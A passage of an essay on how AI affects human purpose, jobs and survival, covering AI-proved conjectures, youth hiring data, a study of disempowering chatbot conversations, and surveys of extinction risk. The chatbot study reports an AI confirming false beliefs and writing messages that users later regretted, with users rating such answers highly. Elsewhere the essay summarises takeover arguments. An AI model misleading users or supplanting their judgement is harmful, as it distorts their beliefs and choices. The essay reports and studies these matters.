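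Others were angry. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk given at the University of California, Berkeley, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, told about 150 students and academics that the profession they were training for might not exist when they graduated. The audience interrupted every slide with questions. After the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI and complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson called that position untenable because the group gave no reason why leaving the problems to people would benefit anyone except mathematicians.

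He is right about who may solve a problem. But the group's complaint is close to a better one, that proofs nobody understands add little to human knowledge. When OpenAI released its 372 results, apparently hardly any of the proofs had a human reader who understood them. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to finish it.

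People could still explain such proofs to one another. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston, who said that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. On that view, AI has left mathematicians plenty to do. But Bessis also recalls announcing his best theorem as a remark at the bottom of a slide and never writing out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would do it, then realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's incentive to write it up. If universities go on rewarding whoever proves something first, AI could remove that incentive across mathematics.

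Being first is becoming a strange thing to reward. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, about how hard it is to compute certain formulas. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician who attended a meeting at OpenAI's offices in August, fears that people could stop doing good research and that human expertise in mathematics could be "totally lost". Whether this happens depends largely on whether anyone will pay people to understand mathematics that AI has already done. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to work on recommendations, and the first theme in Harvard CMSA's *Proofs and Prompts* (2026) is how to evaluate, produce and share research.

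These reactions come from blogs, interviews and one lecture, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write about them. Even so, the same person often expresses both grief and excitement. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), written before the autumn's results, describes both.

### Jobs for young workers

Employment data cover far more people and come closer to measuring market value. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed ones. By June 2026, employment in the most exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. For example, if both groups had started with 100 workers and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the most exposed group would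 have shrunk to about 89.

The gap was 15% a year earlier. It has opened mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people; they don't seem to be dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and employment is flat or rising where AI mostly helps people do their work. Young workers have lost the most ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while older workers have gained in jobs that depend on knowledge learned through practice. Pay has changed much less than employment so far, contrary to most models of wages and automation, which usually assume that wages adjust rather than employment.

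The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or account for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the trends began before generative AI came into wide use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as patterns and don't claim to have shown that AI caused them.

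French data show a partly similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer workers are also leaving their jobs, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people overall as other firms do.

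Canadian evidence suggests more strongly that AI is not the cause of weak hiring. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 in both exposed and unexposed occupations. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada did find that workers in exposed occupations face a higher risk of unemployment than before, but that risk began rising in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. It also found that these workers have more trouble finding jobs but don't lose them more often.

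American graduates as a whole haven't suffered an obvious employment shock either. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class enters the job market. Recent graduates' unemployment rate hadn't risen noticeably compared with earlier summers, or relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

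Both American results could be true. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer and becomes a teacher adds to the gap in exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. She has lost some market value if teaching pays her less, and she may have lost a career she wanted, but other employers still want her. Overall, the evidence suggests a modest fall in what some employers will pay for beginners' textbook knowledge. AI may well have contributed to that fall, but it hasn't made young people's work worthless.

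None of these figures measures leverage. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike at ports along the US East and Gulf coasts. They made up a tiny fraction of the workforce, and machines could already do some of their jobs. Within three days, employers had offered them a pay rise of about 62% over six years. Their leverage came from the damage a strike would do, which a count of jobs wouldn't have shown. People a firm never hired can't go on strike against it, so reduced hiring could weaken young people's leverage before it shows up in unemployment, although they would still have their votes. To find out whether leverage is weakening, researchers would have to track measures such as how much output strikes still stop and how much of a government's revenue comes from taxes on wages.

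### Unemployment compared with retirement

Losing a job usually means losing both an income and a place in society. Retirement helps researchers separate the two. A 64-year-old who starts drawing a pension after three years of unemployment spends his days much as before, often on much the same income. The main change is that nobody expects him to be working.

In *Changing Identity* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running household survey to follow Germans into retirement. Unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job showed no such improvement on average. The obvious explanation is that retirement doesn't carry the stigma of unemployment.

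An earlier study of German men, by Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann (1998), found that lost income accounted for only a small part of the unhappiness that unemployment caused. Surveys like this can underestimate the effect of money, since a drop in income matters more if people expect it to last. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), by Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, avoids part of that problem by using an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The researchers gave some refugees paid work for two months and others a similar amount of money without work. Work improved mental wellbeing considerably more than cash did, and about two thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

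So an income from the government probably wouldn't replace everything people get from jobs. But the evidence from German pensioners suggests that part of what people lose with a job is approval, which society could give for other reasons. The economist Andrew Clark found in 2003 that unemployment hurt British people less when more of the people around them were unemployed too. If AI took nearly everyone's job, being unemployed might stop being embarrassing.

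A study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, gives reason for caution. The closure left most families with no one earning a wage. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers had much more free time but did less with it. Borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half, even after the library stopped charging. Being unemployed alongside their neighbours evidently did little to prevent this decline. The villagers were also very poor, so their apathy may have come more from hardship than from idleness.

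People also feel they have earned their retirement. A 22-year-old who has never had a job can't look back on 40 years of work, and young people are the ones firms seem to be hiring less.

### Handing judgement to a chatbot

People sometimes let AI decide for them before it is better than they are. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, examined 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. It looked for "situational disempowerment", which people experience to the extent that they believe false things, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their own values. This is different from losing resources or influence, and it doesn't include forgetting how to navigate by the stars because one has satellite navigation.

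A conversation rarely shows a person's deepest values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They rated each of three kinds as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| What the AI could distort | What happens | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms false beliefs or invents information | It agrees with a user's delusion about a government plot |
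| Value judgements | The user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user trusts nobody else's moral guidance |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

They also looked for four things that might make users easier to influence: treating the AI as an authority, becoming emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being in a crisis. A small Claude model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated and summarised the rest, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

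Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in only about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude dozens of times what to say to a partner and seemed to send its answers word for word.

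The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, a user had acted on the AI's advice in a way that didn't fit their values. Some of these users had sent a message Claude wrote, immediately regretted it, and told Claude "it wasn't me".

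Small rating errors can distort percentages this low. If the larger model wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except the severe ones. The rates could also be too low, because many people who regret taking an AI's advice never tell it, and some never realise they were misled. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. Even if the true rate were a third of theirs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 25,000 severe cases among them.

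Users' ratings of these conversations are more worrying than the number of conversations. The researchers analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. Users gave lower ratings than average only when they showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, which often meant they had noticed and regretted it. Cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people who chose to leave ratings may have changed.

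A company that trained its AI to earn thumbs-up ratings could therefore end up training it to mislead people. The researchers tested this with a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. On 360 invented prompts, picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the model didn't strongly reward such answers, but training with it wouldn't have fixed the problem.

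This is the study's most useful evidence about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice as one way people keep the economy serving them. That works when customers can tell that a product is bad for them, and many of these users couldn't. Sharma and colleagues add that small distortions can build on one another, because someone who acts on a false belief or borrowed values ends up in circumstances that reflect them. But a lonely man who lets Claude write his love letters can still stop, and they describe society-wide disempowerment as more permanent and more structural than anything in their data.

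Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic at the time of the study. The company made both the chatbot and the models that rated it, and would presumably like low numbers. Douglas and Duvenaud helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, which had already predicted something like the problem the researchers were looking for. The researchers published their prompts and rating scheme, so other companies could repeat the work on their own chatbots, but outsiders can't check the original conversations.

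### From one field to most tasks

AI is still worse than people at many tasks, which softens its effects on all these people. Lee Sedol took up designing board games after he retired. A graduate who can't find a software job can train as a nurse. If AI were better at most tasks, moving to another field would help much less, so the small effects in today's employment data are a poor guide to what would happen then.

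Professional chess also depends on spectators and sponsors who earn their money elsewhere. It could survive full automation if people had other income, but its success today doesn't show that they would have it. Games are an especially favourable case because both players and fans want machines kept out. Korinek and Suh's "nostalgic jobs" would need similar rules to exclude machines, and people who still had the power to write and enforce them.

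The evidence is most informative about people's sense of their own worth. A few people at the top of a field can lose a great deal when a machine surpasses them, but most people who love the activity keep doing it, and some get better. People also clearly want to be needed, not only paid. There is little to observe about moral worth, but nobody seems to have suggested that Lee Sedol's life deserved less protection after AlphaGo beat him.

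These cases offer almost no evidence about human survival. For example, chess players have never depended on chess programs for food or competed with them for housing.

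## Surveys and forecasts of extinction, disempowerment and lost purpose

Researchers have tried to gauge the danger to human survival by asking people to estimate it. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had recently published in leading AI venues. It was the largest survey of its kind, but its answers are now out of date because they came before most of the progress that has made the question pressing.

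### What AI researchers said in 2023

Grace and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a stricter condition than outperforming people at most tasks. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in their 2022 survey. Other respondents were asked almost the same question about occupations instead of tasks, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the question.

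Answers about the danger varied less.

| What the survey asked about | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming machines can do every task | 5% | 38% |

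Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. The second row shows a higher median for it because different people answered each question, and they favoured round numbers. When 47% of them say 10% or more, the median is 5%, and when 51% do, it is 10%. A difference of four percentage points could easily be chance.

The first three questions covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as a single outcome, so their results include no separate figure for extinction. The fourth question mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome.

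Respondents also rated how much concern 11 possible developments deserved over the next 30 years. Fake information ranked highest. The three least often rated as deserving extreme concern were automation leaving most people economically powerless, AI systems with the wrong goals reducing people's role in decisions, and automation making it hard to find meaning in life. Over 30% of respondents still thought each of these deserved substantial or extreme concern.

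### Superforecasters and experts

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with experts on AI and other dangers for a tournament that rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

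The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them, much as it had in the tournament, about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. This time they answered separately for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The table combines the tournament's medians with those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

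| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 experts don't seem more alarmed than the 2022 ones, although only about 30 AI experts answered in 2022 and the institute recruited the two groups differently. In 2022, the experts' forecast for extinction was roughly a fifth to a quarter of their forecast for catastrophe. If the same ratio held in 2026, a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply about a 2% chance of extinction.

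In 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts gave 62% and the public gave 35%.

Expectations of how capable AI will become have changed much more. After the tournament, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, they expect it by about 2047, three years earlier than the experts expect it. The newer definition is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost up to five times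 as much as a person. This probably doesn't explain the whole change, because superforecasters who rated AI's likely effect on society in 2025 gave a higher rating when asked the same question nine months later.

### Arrival and danger in one number

A headline risk combines the chance that outperforming AI arrives with the danger if it does. If $A$ is its arrival and $E$ is extinction caused by AI, then

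$$P(E) = P(A)\,P(E \mid A) + \bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr)\,P(E \mid \text{not } A)$$

Two forecasters can report the same risk of extinction from AI but disagree about how dangerous it would be to have AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Suppose both think weaker AI couldn't kill everyone. The first gives the stronger AI a 10% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of causing extinction if it does. The second is certain it will arrive and gives it a 5% chance of causing extinction. Both report a risk of 5%, but if the AI did arrive, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's would stay at 5%.

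The superforecasters' answers from 2022 can be split in the same way. Dividing their 0.38% chance of extinction by their 13% chance that such AI arrives gives about a 3% chance of extinction if it does. This is rough, since one figure runs to 2100 and the other to 2070. But if they now gave such AI an 80% chance of arriving and thought it just as dangerous as before, their extinction forecast would be about 2.3%, six times as high.

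The 2026 panel comes closer to measuring the effect of being outperformed, because it compares a slow world, where AI assists people, with one where AI matches or beats them. The experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% in the second world, five times the 2% they gave for the slow one. They put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 15% in the second world. In the slow world, they attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of around 7%. Dividing medians like this is crude, but it suggests that the experts expected other dangers to add about five points in either world. They apparently didn't expect more capable AI to prevent many catastrophes, so its net effect on their forecasts was to raise the total risk.

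The two worlds differ in more than AI's ability, though. Forecasters said that fast progress is dangerous because it gives laws and institutions less time to adapt. AI that is still an assistant in 2030 could also outperform everyone by 2050, so some of the 2% forecast for the slow world may come from AI that outperforms people.

In the current wording of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. People have often quoted the 23%, but it is not the probability that experts give the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it.

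### Why discussion changed so few minds

Some experts may disagree about the risk because they have never studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. But people who know the arguments well also disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people on opposite sides. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

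They also looked for events by 2030 that might change their minds. One of the best they found would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. The groups mostly disagreed about what would happen later in the century, so events in the next few years would do little to resolve the disagreement. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong.

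Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the beliefs behind such forecasts in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists and traced each disagreement to its source. On existential risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, 19% were about present facts, and 11% were about values.

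Two of the guests were Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks the risk is close to zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many good AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and argues that people could not correct a mistake that led to extinction.

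The pessimists most commonly argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The optimists mostly replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that machines designed by people won't have dangerous drives. These are disagreements about control. If survey respondents think as the guests do, their estimates mainly reflect the takeover argument, and we can learn little from them about whether people would be in danger because nobody needed their work.

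Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the language models often had to infer values the guests hadn't stated. But the result fits what happened in the adversarial collaboration. Evidence could in principle settle causal disagreements like these, though perhaps not in time to matter.

### Who answers, and what they can know

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers. The median answer before the event was 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The Harvard survey changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend. Grace and colleagues found that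 most groups of researchers were about equally likely to respond, which is reassuring, but the more worried members of each group may still have responded more often.

The form of the answer can matter even more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with different examples to guide them. People whose answers depend this much on the format don't have a settled probability in mind.

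"Catastrophe" varies just as much in meaning. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 of them had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The institute's panel gave a 1% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030, even with rapid progress. The two groups were clearly thinking about different kinds of events.

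Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and nobody could check the forecasts after it happened. Shorter-term questions from the 2022 tournament offer a partial test of the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on 38 of these questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate, so the scores give no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the tournament, compares these forecasts to surveys of inflation forecasts, which go back to the 1960s. Regular surveys would show how beliefs about extinction change, but inflation forecasts, unlike extinction forecasts, can also be checked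 against what happened.

### The public on control and purpose

Pollsters usually ask people how worried they are about an outcome, which doesn't measure how likely they think it is. Someone who thinks the chance of human extinction is 1% could reasonably be very concerned. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. More were worried about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

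AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September. It found 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both priorities.

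Polls by Elon University in North Carolina come closer to measuring people's sense of their own worth. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May, 64% of 1,505 adults agreed that AI, by "replacing human beings in most tasks", would undermine people's sense of purpose and meaning. The other 36% preferred a statement that AI would help people find greater purpose by "freeing human beings from most routine tasks". Being replaced in most tasks is different from being freed from routine ones, so a person could consistently believe both statements. The poll therefore shows that many people fear losing their purpose, but not how many would still fear it if both statements described the same change.

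A second Elon poll, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), found that 65% of adults thought people would lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI made work less meaningful. Among workers, 70% said paid work was extremely or very important to their own sense of meaning, and 52% of all adults thought AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. "Dignity" here means how people would feel about themselves. Neither poll included a question about whether people's lives would matter less, so these results don't support the worth claim.

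Forecasters are less pessimistic about how satisfied people will be with their lives, but they expect little improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 85 if it is slow. But most groups expected average life satisfaction around the world, now 5.44 out of 10, to be only about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI improves. Some of those who expected no gain, or a fall, mentioned a "crisis in human purpose". Others pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed the average much.

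So far, people report milder effects on themselves than they predict for everyone else. In the May poll, 56% of those who used language models thought the models were smarter than they were, up from 49% in early 2025. Only 5% said that thinking about AI made them feel useless always or very often. Even if all of that 5% also thought AI was smarter, more than nine in ten of those who thought so would not feel useless that often.
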